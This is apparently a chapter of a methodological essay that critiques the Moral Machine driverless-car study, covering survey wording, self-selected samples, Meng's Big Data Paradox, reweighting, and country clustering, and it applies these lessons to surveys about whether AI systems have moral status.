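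Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, told 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that would kill either one pedestrian or two. Respondents could choose an outcome or opt for a random draw with a 50% probability of each. Saving the two was the most popular answer, at 67.6%, but 30.6% chose the draw. In a second scenario, an algorithm had to send a single specialist to one of two Covid patients, one aged 50 with a 75% chance of survival and the other aged 59 with an 85% chance. Of 372 participants, 51.1% left the decision to chance. Randomising seems to appeal more when neither outcome is obviously better.

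Bodenschatz and colleagues also ran a version with money at stake. Students in a German laboratory earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then had to choose whether one person or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer decide at random. The random option was chosen by 34.6% of 52 students when the decision was hypothetical and by 46% of 50 when the losses were real. The researchers conclude that chance appeals more when the consequences are real, but with groups this small the difference could easily be noise. A separate group of 72 students rated the morality of the three choices, and half rated the person who had randomised as the most moral. So at least some people who choose chance seem to think it is right, rather than just wanting to avoid a decision. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, found that respondents judged random decisions the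 most just, though slightly more of them said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

People might value random choice for its own sake or because it is impartial. De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* that people are more outraged by cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group than by cars that choose at random, even when the victims are not from the group the person favours. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest that randomness looked good in such studies because it was the only impartial option.

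To test this, they gave 102 participants dilemmas between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions that differed only in whether the impartial option had the car do nothing, choose at random or alternate. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time overall. The share was 76% when the car would do nothing, 67% when it would choose at random and 61% when it would alternate.

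Some of those who chose inaction may not have cared about impartiality. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites earlier evidence that people want a car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this leads to the best outcome. Fairness seems to be the only likely reason to want a car to alternate between victims, and a majority still chose that option. This supports the idea that impartiality is a large part of what people want, though 102 participants are too few to settle how much the choice of rule matters.

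The studies also show how far the answers depend on the description of the impartial option:

| Impartial option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Do nothing, choose at random or alternate (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

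The samples differ, so the changes cannot all be attributed to wording. Still, support for impartiality on gender hardly varies with the wording, whereas support for impartiality on age ranges from a large majority to a minority. In the most recent study, 58.8% wanted to save the child. A researcher who added just one of these options to a survey could report that most people want cars to ignore age or that most don't, depending on which option it was.

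Researchers can easily add an equality option without defining what it means. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how people reason about a Moral Machine dilemma with an AI teammate, includes a rule that treats all lives equally, in response to criticism of forced choice. The researchers describe this option as randomisation, but a participant who chose it might just as well have wanted the car to stay in its lane.

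### Opinions that people may not have

There may be no fact about what most people think a car should do about age. Awad and colleagues consider this possibility in their reply, where they say the two methods might measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or might bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If people have no view, adding an equality option won't help, because it only lets them express a view that the other answers leave out.

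Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Supporters argue that without it, people who have no opinion will make one up. Krosnick and colleagues argued against it in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys. They found that "no opinion" attracted mainly people with less education and people who put little effort into the survey. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time, so they concluded that the option may discourage people from reporting opinions they do have.

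Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the question again with 4,810 Americans in an online panel. Everyone said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, but only a random part of the sample could answer "don't know". One participant complained that they had said they didn't know to a question on the federal estate tax, then had to answer it again a few pages later without that option. They asked the researchers to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

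Offering "don't know" changed the balance of opinion on only some of the issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It mattered more on less prominent issues and among people who knew less about politics. Participants who could answer "don't know" but still gave an opinion were also more confident in that opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien expected people without an opinion to guess when they had to answer, which would pull the result towards 50–50. They acknowledge that people might instead rely on some general consideration, which could push the result in either direction.

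A middle option is no substitute for "don't know". *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) reports on face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain. When people gave a "neither/nor" answer, the interviewer asked what they meant. Only 16% of them on the European Commission, 13% on nanotechnology and 25% on genetically modified food said their opinion was right in the middle. Most had no opinion. On the European Commission, 30% of all respondents answered "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", so people who were actually neutral made up about 5% of the sample.

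Sturgis and colleagues think that people choose the middle option to avoid admitting ignorance. Among those without an opinion, people who chose the middle tended to be more interested in politics or science than those who said "don't know". When the researchers repeated two of the questions and printed "don't know" on the card for half of a new sample, just as many people chose the middle as before. Asking a follow-up question did reveal who had no opinion. Even then, a moderate answer can be hard to classify. Kowalski and Perrin (2024), in *I have to pick a percentage now*, examine how respondents fit subtle or even contradictory ideas into answers such as "moderate" and "don't know".

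The unmarked midpoint of the Moral Machine's sliders has the same ambiguity. Players who left the gender slider in the middle may have firmly believed that cars should ignore sex, or they may have had no idea whether cars should.

### A yes-or-no question about AI

Suppose a survey asks whether any AI systems have moral status and allows only "yes" or "no". Of the population, 20% are convinced that some do, 30% are convinced that none do, and 50% have never thought about it. If the last group guesses at random, the survey will find 45% for "yes" and 55% for "no", and a headline might report that the public is evenly divided. If they all reason that a computer is just a machine and answer "no", the result will be 20% to 80%, and the headline might report overwhelming rejection. The difference comes entirely from people without a view.

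This example is more extreme than anything Elkjær and Wlezien found, but the issues they studied included abortion and the minimum wage, and most Americans have heard the arguments about those many times. The moral status of AI is probably closer to nanotechnology in 2008. Many people will have heard of AI but had no reason to form an opinion about its moral status.

Adding "don't know" would help, but on this topic it could mean at least two things. Someone may never have considered the matter, or may have considered it carefully and decided that nobody can yet tell whether an AI system feels anything. The second is a substantive position, and discarding it as missing data is the same mistake as leaving out the equality option. Others may think the answer depends on the system. A yes-or-no question gives none of these people a fitting answer, and many of them would probably choose the middle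 of a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", where they would look like moderates. A follow-up question like the one Sturgis and colleagues used could separate them.

Comparisons between AI systems need similar care. Ladak, Harris and Anthis made participants choose which of two artificial beings it would be more wrong to harm. Letting them call the two cases equal would be an improvement, but that option would attract both people who think harming either being would be seriously wrong and people who think neither can be wronged. Those who chose "equal" could therefore disagree about whether there is a victim, whereas in the Moral Machine they could disagree about what the car should do next.

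Researchers can also vary the wording at random within one sample. For example, they could ask some participants whether an AI system could have moral status, others whether it could matter for its own sake, and others whether a person could wrong it. If the answers stay about as steady as those on gender and self-driving cars, they probably reflect a settled opinion. If they vary as widely as the answers on age, any single percentage will depend heavily on which question was asked.

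## Two million volunteers and the public they stand for

People found the Moral Machine through a friend's link, a YouTube video or the news, and those who were offline, busy or uninterested never took part. Better questions would not have changed who answered. The results describe a wider public only if the people who did not take part would have answered in much the same way.

### Who played

Awad and colleagues know players' sex, age and education only from the fifth who filled in the optional questionnaire. About 70% of these respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The nine effects had the same direction and roughly the same size among respondents as in the full data, so respondents may well be typical of players.

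The number of players varied widely between countries. Awad and colleagues compared only the 130 countries and territories, out of 233, that had at least 100 respondents. Samples in those 130 ranged from 101 people to 448,125, nearly a fifth of all players.

The worldwide effects pool all the decisions, so each country counts in proportion to how many people there played. Awad and colleagues discuss two alternatives in their supplement. They could have given every country the same weight, but Luxembourg would then count as much as India. Weighting countries by population would have made the Indians who played represent more than a billion people. They consider all three options justifiable and open to criticism. "Global preferences" could therefore have referred to three different sets of numbers, and the published set depends on where the game went viral.

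### How the researchers defend the sample

Awad and colleagues argue that the players resemble the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early, that the sample is broader than most laboratory samples, and that reweighting the American data to match the census changes little.

Nobody has a list of future early adopters, and the researchers admit it would be hard to check whether women make up 28% of them, as they do of the players. Driverless cars can also hit people who never buy one, and the early-adopter argument fits poorly with the researchers' own view that the wider public, not just buyers, will have to accept the cars.

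The comparison with laboratory studies is partly fair, since many of them rely on students. But a laboratory experiment often tests whether a psychological process exists, and an unusual sample may be good enough for that. An estimate of how strongly the world prefers to spare the young is a claim about a population, and a sample much broader than a psychology class can still represent that population poorly.

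The reweighting deserves more attention, because it is an actual test.

### Matching American players to the census

Awad and colleagues used post-stratification, which means reweighting the answers so that the sample matches the population on known traits. They sorted the American players who had filled in the questionnaire by six age bands, two genders, five income levels and five levels of education, which gives 300 cells. They sorted 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey in the same way. Players fell into 280 of the cells. The researchers dropped the other 20, which held less than 4% of the census records.

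They then divided each cell's share of the census records by its share of the players and used the result as a weight. If women in their sixties with a certain income and education make up 1% of the population but 0.1% of players, each of their answers counts ten times. If young male graduates with a certain income make up 2% of the population but 8% of players, each of their answers counts as a quarter of an answer.

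Most of the effects hardly changed, the exception being the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest effects kept their order. This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not create the main American results, and it fits with how little answers differed between men and women or between older and younger players.

Reweighting cannot correct for differences within a cell, though. The researchers concede that it rests on a "strong assumption" that players resemble non-players in the same cell. Imagine a cell of retired women in which one in ten follows news about AI. Of those who follow it, 80% would spare a child over an old man, compared with 60% of the rest, so the true figure for the cell is 62%. If only the women who follow AI news play the game, the cell's average will be 80%, and giving the cell more weight will make the overall result less accurate.

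The check also left out religion, which the US census does not ask about. Yet players who were one standard deviation more religious were about nine percentage points more likely to spare humans over pets, one of the largest differences the researchers found between players. If American players were half a standard deviation less religious than Americans in general, the estimate of how strongly Americans prefer sparing humans over pets could be off by four or five points, and reweighting by age, gender, income and education might barely reduce the error. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may well include too many young non-religious men.

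They ran this check only for the United States and note that the other 129 countries would each need their own.

### Why two million answers may be worth twenty-six

It is natural to think that a sample of two million must come close to the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it need not. He proved that the error of a sample average is the product of three quantities:

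error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The term ρ is the correlation, across the population, between taking part and the answer a person would give. It is zero if people who would say yes and people who would say no are equally likely to take part. The formula is an identity, so it holds however the sample came about, provided people's recorded answers are their real ones.

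A random sample keeps ρ extremely small, typically around 1 divided by the square root of the population size. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, the sample lacks the mixing that random selection provides.

As an illustration, take the world's internet users as the population, at 3.5 billion, and a yes-or-no question on which they divide evenly. Suppose that 2.3 million of them answer and that ρ is 0.005, which sounds negligible:

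- *f* = 2.3 million / 3.5 billion ≈ 0.00066
- √((1 − *f*)/*f*) ≈ 39
- error ≈ 0.005 × 39 × 0.5 ≈ 0.098

The result is off by about 10 percentage points, the typical error for a random sample of about 26 people (0.5/√26 ≈ 0.098). The usual margin of error assumes random sampling and would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, so researchers who relied on it would be very confident in a wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

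The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of the 2016 US presidential election. In the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey, people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely than others to report it, and the correlation was about −0.005. Meng calculated that answers from 1% of eligible voters, also about 2.3 million people, would have been no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

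The same correlation implies much stronger selection when the fraction of people taking part is as small as the Moral Machine's. In the illustration, about 8 in every 10,000 people who would say yes take part, compared with 5 in every 10,000 who would say no, a ratio of about 1.5. In the election case, the ratio is only about 1.1. With that ratio, the error in the illustration would fall to about 2.5 points, and the sample would again be worth about 400 people. Nobody can tell from the Moral Machine's data which ratio is closer to the truth, because the data include only people who took part. With either ratio, the number of players makes almost no difference to the error, which would have stayed the same if another 20 million people had joined for the same reasons.

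An error of 10 percentage points would not reverse the largest preferences, such as those for sparing humans over pets and the young over the old. But the preferences for sparing women, for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course had shares of only 53% to 55%, so a moderate imbalance in who played could have produced any of them.

### Large surveys that missed

In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed 10 million ballots for a presidential poll, using its own subscriber list, car registrations and telephone directories. About 2.3 million people replied (RealClearPublicAffairs, 2021). The final returns were 1,293,669 for Alfred Landon and 972,897 for Franklin Roosevelt (History Matters). The magazine predicted that Landon would win 57% of the vote, but Roosevelt won with 61%. Weighting the replies by how people had voted in 1932 would have predicted the right winner but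 still left a large error.

A more recent case comes from 2021, when Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook were surveying American Facebook users about Covid-19 and receiving about 250,000 responses a week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this survey and two others with the government's record of how many adults had received a first vaccine dose. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) did the same for India, where Facebook users answered a version of the same survey.

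| Survey | How it reached people | Typical number of answers | Overestimate of vaccinated adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook survey, US | Invitations to a random sample of users | 250,000 a week | 17 points (May 2021) |
| Census Household Pulse, US | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points (May 2021) |
| Axios-Ipsos, US | Online panel, recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4 points (May 2021) |
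| Facebook survey, India | Invitations to users | 25,000 a week | 37 points (average, May to September 2021) |
| CVoter, India | Telephone interviews with a probability sample | 2,700 a week | 14 points (average, May to September 2021) |

By Meng's measure, the American Facebook survey in April 2021 was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people, and the Indian one was typically as accurate as a random sample of two.

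All five surveys had already weighted their answers. The American Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not education, and the share of people without a college degree in its weighted sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau's survey adjusted for both education and race and was still off by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, as Facebook did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while Facebook's at the time was 11 points too high, so careful recruitment evidently improved accuracy more than careful weighting did.

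Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two designers of the Facebook survey, argue in *Big data, big problems* that its critics judged it by the wrong standard. Meng's identity concerns the average of a population, whereas the designers had built the survey to spot trends and compare places. A survey that overstates vaccination by 15 points in every state still ranks the states correctly. On 27 March 2021, when the survey ranked the states about as badly as it ever did, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it. By early May, the survey's ranking agreed closely with the official one.

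This matters for the Moral Machine because much of its analysis compares countries. Even a badly skewed sample could reveal real differences between countries if it were skewed in the same way everywhere. But the Facebook survey was skewed very differently in the two countries that Yang and colleagues examined. Before weighting, 84% of the Indian respondents were men, while 67% of the American respondents were women. An unweighted comparison of the two countries would have largely compared Indian men with American women. Awad and colleagues take the sensible pattern of differences between countries as a sign that their data are reliable, but they did not check whether the game attracted the same sort of person in each country.

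### WEIRD people in 233 territories

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) made the related complaint that behavioural scientists tended to present findings from a narrow group as facts about people in general. They coined the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Western industrialised countries have 12% of the world's population, but 96% of research participants in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007 came from them. Henrich and colleagues reviewed evidence that WEIRD participants are often outliers, in areas that range from fairness and moral reasoning to visual illusions.

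Joseph Henrich later co-wrote the Moral Machine paper, and the project's reach addresses part of his complaint. But Henrich and his colleagues had also objected to narrow sampling within countries. In a leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Data from 233 territories don't solve this problem if the players in each territory are those with an internet connection, a college education and a taste for games about technology. A software developer in Lagos who plays the Moral Machine may have more in common with a developer in Oslo than with a farmer a hundred miles away. Adding countries makes a sample less Western, but the people in it can still be educated and, by local standards, rich.

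In India, 74% of respondents to the Facebook survey had been to college, compared with 13% of adults nationally. Most respondents also lived in cities, whereas 69% of Indians live in the countryside. The Moral Machine was a game about driverless cars and never had a Hindi version, so it seems unlikely to have reached a more representative group of Indians than the Facebook survey did.

Henrich and colleagues allow that a narrow sample can support a general claim, for example when researchers have good evidence that people vary little on the matter or that the sample lies near the middle of the human range. The small differences between groups of players are some evidence that people vary little, at least about humans and pets. But that evidence comes from people who chose to play, and college-educated volunteers are far from the middle of a population in which 13% have been to college.

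### What other samples can repair

In a probability sample, researchers draw addresses or telephone numbers at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. People can't volunteer, and researchers invite them whether or not they are interested in the topic. The company behind the Axios-Ipsos survey provides tablets and internet access to panel members who have none. People can still decline, and only about half of those invited to an Axios-Ipsos wave responded. The Indian telephone survey had a 14-point error despite starting with a sound sampling method. Small samples can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

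Quota panels are cheaper. A company recruits people who are willing to take surveys and fills quotas, such as a certain number of women over 60, until the sample resembles the population on the chosen traits. Petrutiu (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, observes that participants on crowdsourcing platforms tend to be white, and younger than the national populations they come from. Quotas for age and ethnicity would correct those imbalances, but not any other differences between people who answer surveys for money and the rest of the population. Panels have one advantage over a viral website, because people usually join before they know what the surveys will be about, though on some platforms they can still pick the studies that appeal to them.

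Multilevel reweighting (multilevel regression and post-stratification) helps with cells that have few or no respondents. A statistical model first estimates the average answer in every cell, using information from similar cells where responses are sparse. The researcher then weights each estimate by the cell's size in the census. This could have filled the 20 empty cells in the American data and made the estimates for cells with only a handful of players more stable. It would also have allowed finer cells, with region added, for instance. But like ordinary post-stratification, the method assumes that players resemble other people of the same age, sex, income and education. If they don't, the estimates will reflect that difference, including those for the empty cells.

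Awad and colleagues argue that recruiting nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult, and that testing nine factors in each would have been close to impossible. They may be right about hundreds of countries, but a project described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science measured traits such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks in representative samples from 80 countries. It covered 80,000 people, or about 1,000 per country.

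A thousand people would also have been enough for most of the nine factors. If each played one session, they would face a total of 2,000 dilemmas about age, enough to estimate the share who spared the young to within two or three percentage points. A sample of the 26 million scenes is enough to estimate an average over all of them, and Awad and colleagues themselves calculated the nine effects for a country with 101 players. The larger sample made finer detail possible, such as the effect of each individual character. Representative samples would have cost far more than a website, and the researchers warned policymakers not to treat their data as the final word. They hoped governments would go on to organise inclusive public consultations.

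### Who answers a survey about AI minds

An interest in technology probably made people more likely to play the Moral Machine, but there is no obvious reason it would make them keener to save children or pedestrians. In Meng's terms, the correlation between taking part and the answer might be small for most of the nine effects. The link is much closer in a survey about whether AI systems can feel or matter morally. People who talk to a chatbot every evening, work on AI or fear it are more likely both to open such a survey and to have a firm answer. Yang and colleagues raise the same worry about Covid-19 surveys, which may have attracted people who were more concerned about infection.

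The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Enthusiasts may be more likely than others to believe that a system has feelings, or they may know more about how it works and be harder to convince. These effects could cancel out in the average, but the survey would still overestimate how many people have a view, because those who have never thought about the question have the least reason to take part.

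In the imaginary population described earlier, 20% think some AI systems have moral status, 30% think none do and the rest have no opinion. If people with an opinion are three times as likely to respond as those without one, 30% of respondents will say "yes", 45% will say "no" and only 25% will have no opinion. A "don't know" option will not help much if the people who would choose it don't respond.

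Reweighting to the census does not solve this, because no census counts people who are interested in AI. There is also no independent count of how many people believe that an AI system can suffer, so a survey could be wrong by 20 points without anyone knowing. By contrast, election results revealed the error in the *Literary Digest* poll, and vaccination records revealed the error in the Facebook survey.

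Researchers can still reduce the problem by leaving the topic out of the invitation, or by adding a few questions about AI to a general survey that people have already agreed to take. They can also ask respondents how often they use AI and how closely they follow news about it, then weight the answers to match a good probability survey that asked the same questions. The Moral Machine's questionnaire had four questions on attitudes towards machine intelligence, but Awad and colleagues did not use the answers in the *Nature* paper or its supplement. Those answers might at least have shown whether enthusiasts and sceptics among the players made different choices.

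## Three clusters of countries, and what they show about culture

How often players spared the young, larger groups or the rich depended partly on where they lived, and players in neighbouring countries often gave similar answers. Awad and colleagues summarised these differences by sorting 130 countries and territories into three "moral clusters", which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. Whether the clusters justify claims about what the East or the West believes depends on how the researchers formed them and how much the countries differ.

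### How the algorithm formed the clusters

The researchers calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each country. They then standardised them, so that each effect became a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the country's effect, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that effect across the 130 countries. A country with a z-score of −1 for age favours the young by one standard deviation less than the average country.

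Nine z-scores place a country at a point in a nine-dimensional space, and the distance between two points measures how differently the two countries' players answered on average. Hierarchical clustering starts with every country in a cluster of its own. It merges two clusters, then two more, and continues until a single cluster holds all the countries. At each step, Ward's method picks the merger that adds least to the total spread within clusters. For two clusters with *m* and *n* countries, whose averages lie a distance *d* apart, the merger adds

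m × n / (m + n) × d²

The mergers form a tree. A researcher can cut it near the bottom to get dozens of small clusters or near the top to get a few large ones. The Moral Machine's three clusters come from a cut near the top.

This procedure always produces clusters, even from evenly scattered points, so the existence of three clusters is not itself a finding. Awad and colleagues compared Ward's method with other methods, using two indices of how compact and well separated the clusters were. On one index, Ward's method beat the two other merging rules below 20 clusters, though K-means, a different kind of algorithm, did better still. On the other index, a rule based on average distances did best below ten clusters. At three clusters, then, Ward's method was the best of the three merging rules on only one index. The researchers preferred it for its performance over the whole range of cluster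 numbers.

The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, with the Scandinavian and English-speaking countries forming separate branches. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and several current or former French territories.

The Eastern countries had a much weaker preference than the other two clusters for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern countries had stronger preferences than the other clusters for the young, people of high status, women and the fit, but a much weaker preference for humans over pets. The Western countries had a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and legal over illegal crossers, to about the same extent.

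### Small gaps that look large

Awad and colleagues chart these differences as average z-scores, where zero is the average country. The Eastern cluster is well below zero for sparing the young because its players did so less often than players elsewhere, though they still favored the young over the old.

The team's results website rescales the numbers in another way. For each feature, the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used these scores to test whether language models in charge of robots distinguish between countries, and traced the scores back to the raw effects. In all 130 countries, players favoured the larger group, the young and people of high status. Japan's raw effect for sparing more characters is 0.374, so Japanese players saved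 the larger group in about 69% of the dilemmas about number. Its rescaled score is 0.00 because that preference was the weakest of any country's, but the score could be mistaken for indifference to numbers.

For age, the scores and the checks in the paper's appendix imply that the weakest national effect was about 0.32. The raw effects of the four countries in the study follow from that:

| Country | Score on the website | Approximate AMCE for age | Share of age dilemmas in which players spared the young |
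|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |

China and the United States are more than half the scale apart on the website, but their players differed by about seven percentage points. That difference is real, given how many people played in both countries, but it is much smaller than most people would guess from the scores or the chart.

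Standardising affects which countries cluster together, as well as how the clusters look, because it gives all nine features equal weight. Across countries, the effect for humans over pets ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so players saved the humans in about 65% to 85% of dilemmas. The effect for staying on course ranged only from about 0 to 0.1, which corresponds to shares of 50% to 55%. After standardisation, both ranges count equally in deciding which countries are alike. One reason to standardise is that the features with the widest ranges would otherwise dominate the result. But two countries can then end up in different clusters partly because of differences of two or three percentage points on a matter that hardly anyone in either country cares about.

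Chance makes this worse for countries with few players. The smallest sample had 101 people. If each played one session, they faced about 200 age dilemmas between them. With players sparing the young about three quarters of the time, the standard error of that share is

√(0.745 × 0.255 / 202) ≈ 0.031

An AMCE is the difference between two shares that add up to 1, so its standard error is twice that of either share, about 0.06. Apart from two small territories, all the national effects for age lie between about 0.32 and 0.585, which suggests a standard deviation of around 0.05. So in the smallest samples, chance alone could shift a country's estimate by about as much as countries typically differ. Every dilemma included the choice of whether to stay on course, so the standard error for that feature is smaller in such a sample, about 0.03, but it is still larger than the typical difference between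 countries on that feature.

The algorithm doesn't account for any of this, and treats a point based on 101 people as if it were as exact as one based on 448,125. The two territories outside the range are Guernsey, at 0.642, and Réunion, at 0.598. People there may have an unusually strong preference for sparing the young, but small samples tend to produce the most extreme values in any ranking. Ng and Kasneci infer that the website leaves both territories out. Including them would have changed the age scores of Ng and Kasneci's four countries by up to 0.12, even with the same answers from people in those countries.

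### How well the clusters match a map of cultures

The researchers also compared their clusters with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which sorts countries into nine cultural groups, such as Confucian, Orthodox and Latin American. They cut their tree into nine clusters to match.

Awad and colleagues measured agreement in two ways, purity and maximum matching. For purity, they found the most common cultural group in each cluster and counted the countries that belonged to it. This gave 63 of 107 countries, or 0.589. Maximum matching is stricter because it pairs each cluster with a different cultural group, while purity lets several clusters count as the same one. It gave 58 countries, or 0.542. Both values were far higher than in 1,000 random assignments of countries to clusters.

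The clusters clearly have something to do with culture or geography, but about four in ten countries don't fit. Random assignment is also a weak baseline. Neighbouring countries share languages, websites and levels of wealth as well as values, and any of these could make their players answer alike. The comparison used nine clusters, so it didn't test the three large ones.

The list of the nine clusters contains some odd companions. France is with Morocco and Algeria, which fits the researchers' remark about French influence, but also with Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Mongolia. Vietnam and Tunisia are with the United States, Britain and Canada. Brazil is with Poland, Russia and Kazakhstan, although Awad and colleagues describe the Latin American countries as cleanly separated in a branch of their own. That branch also includes Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines. Kenya forms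 a cluster by itself. (Austria appears twice, and the one listed between Britain and New Zealand is presumably Australia.)

Because the nine clusters are branches of the same tree as the three, Hungary and Mongolia are classified as "Southern" and Vietnam as "Western". Chance may explain where some small countries ended up, but it is a poor explanation for France, which had one of the larger samples. French players probably did answer more like Hungarian and Moroccan players than like German ones, at least on these nine features when weighted equally. But this similarity is hard to attribute to a shared culture, unless "culture" means whatever makes players answer alike. In that case, the clusters would reflect culture by definition, so they couldn't be evidence that culture shapes moral preferences.

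### Individualism, law, inequality and women's health

If national differences reflect culture, they should correlate with other known features of the countries. Awad and colleagues report several such correlations using Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Players in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group (ρ = 0.50) and for saving the young (ρ = 0.43). The researchers suggest that individualistic cultures stress the value of each person, which favors saving more people, while collectivistic cultures stress respect for older members of the community.

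The World Bank's rule of law measure reflects how far people trust and obey a society's rules. Players in countries that scored higher were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally (0.30). A one standard deviation increase in the measure went with a 3.4 percentage point increase in sparing those who crossed legally. Players in richer countries were also less forgiving. The researchers presume that people in countries with weaker institutions are used to seeing others break rules without punishment.

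In countries with greater economic inequality, players treated executives and homeless people more unequally. In countries where women fared better in health and survival, a measure that accounts for sex-selective abortion and infanticide, players more strongly preferred to spare female characters.

The researchers also compared each country's distance from the United States on the nine effects with its cultural distance from the United States, based on the World Values Survey, and found a correlation of 0.49. In a regression that also included geographical distance, the two distances together explained only 18% of the variation among 65 countries. Because every country is compared only with the United States, two countries can count as equally different from it even if they differ in opposite directions, one favouring the young much more and the other much less.

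Plausible explanations are easy to find after the fact. If collectivistic countries had shown the stronger preference for saving the larger group, that would have seemed just as natural, since collectivists are supposed to put the group before the individual. The individualism scores also have a weakness, because they come from Geert Hofstede's index, which is based largely on answers from IBM employees around the world.

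In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) predicted in advance that people in collectivistic cultures would be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries and found no strong association between collectivism and judgements of these dilemmas. Their participants rated how acceptable it was to kill one person to save others, while the Moral Machine mostly compared groups that differed by a few extra characters, so the result doesn't refute the Moral Machine's correlation. But it makes it risky to treat individualism as a general explanation of how countries weigh lives.

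### Do sensible correlations vindicate the sample?

Awad and colleagues argue that the correlations support the validity of their data even though the players selected themselves. If players had clicked at random, or if the game had reached the same kind of technology enthusiast everywhere and nationality had made no difference, their answers would not correlate with the World Values Survey or the World Bank's figures. This is a good reason to believe the differences between countries contain real information.

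The correlations are evidence for the order of the countries, but not for the size of the preferences, such as the share of Mexicans who would spare the young. As with the Facebook survey on vaccination, an error that is the same everywhere does not change the ranking. Standardising even removes the error from the scores, because it subtracts the average across countries. If players everywhere spared the young ten percentage points too often, the z-scores, the tree and all the correlations would be the same as without the error.

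The bias may well differ between countries, though. Awad and colleagues note in their supplement that high-status people are probably overrepresented among the players, especially in countries with high income inequality, and that this may explain why players there favoured high-status characters.

Two countries whose populations have identical views could still produce different results. Suppose the well-off in both countries prefer to save executives and the poor don't. If people of all incomes play the game in the more equal country, but mostly the well-off have the time and internet access to play in the other, the unequal country will show a stronger preference for executives. The correlation with inequality will then look like a cultural difference. So although the correlation makes sense, and the researchers cite it as a sign that their data are reliable despite self-selection, self-selection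 could be what produced it.

The same could be true of the rule of law, which tends to be stronger in richer countries, where wealth also affects who is online. A better test would be to compare similar people across countries, such as women in their forties with a secondary education, and check whether the countries kept the same order. Like any reweighting, this could not correct for differences between people who choose to play such a game and people who don't.

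### The same ranking in 42 countries

Another part of the Moral Machine site offered three classic trolley cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people who responded to all three. In each case, a man can save five people from a runaway railway car at the cost of one life:

- In *Switch*, he can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person.
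- In *Loop*, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the body of the one person stops the car.
- In *Footbridge*, he can push a large man off a bridge into its path.

Averaged over countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied widely. Support for the sacrifice was generally lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

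Part of that apparent gap comes from the choice of countries. Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person, and China and Japan were among the Eastern countries least willing. Comparing these countries therefore overstates the difference between East and West. Asian countries also varied widely, more than Western ones did.

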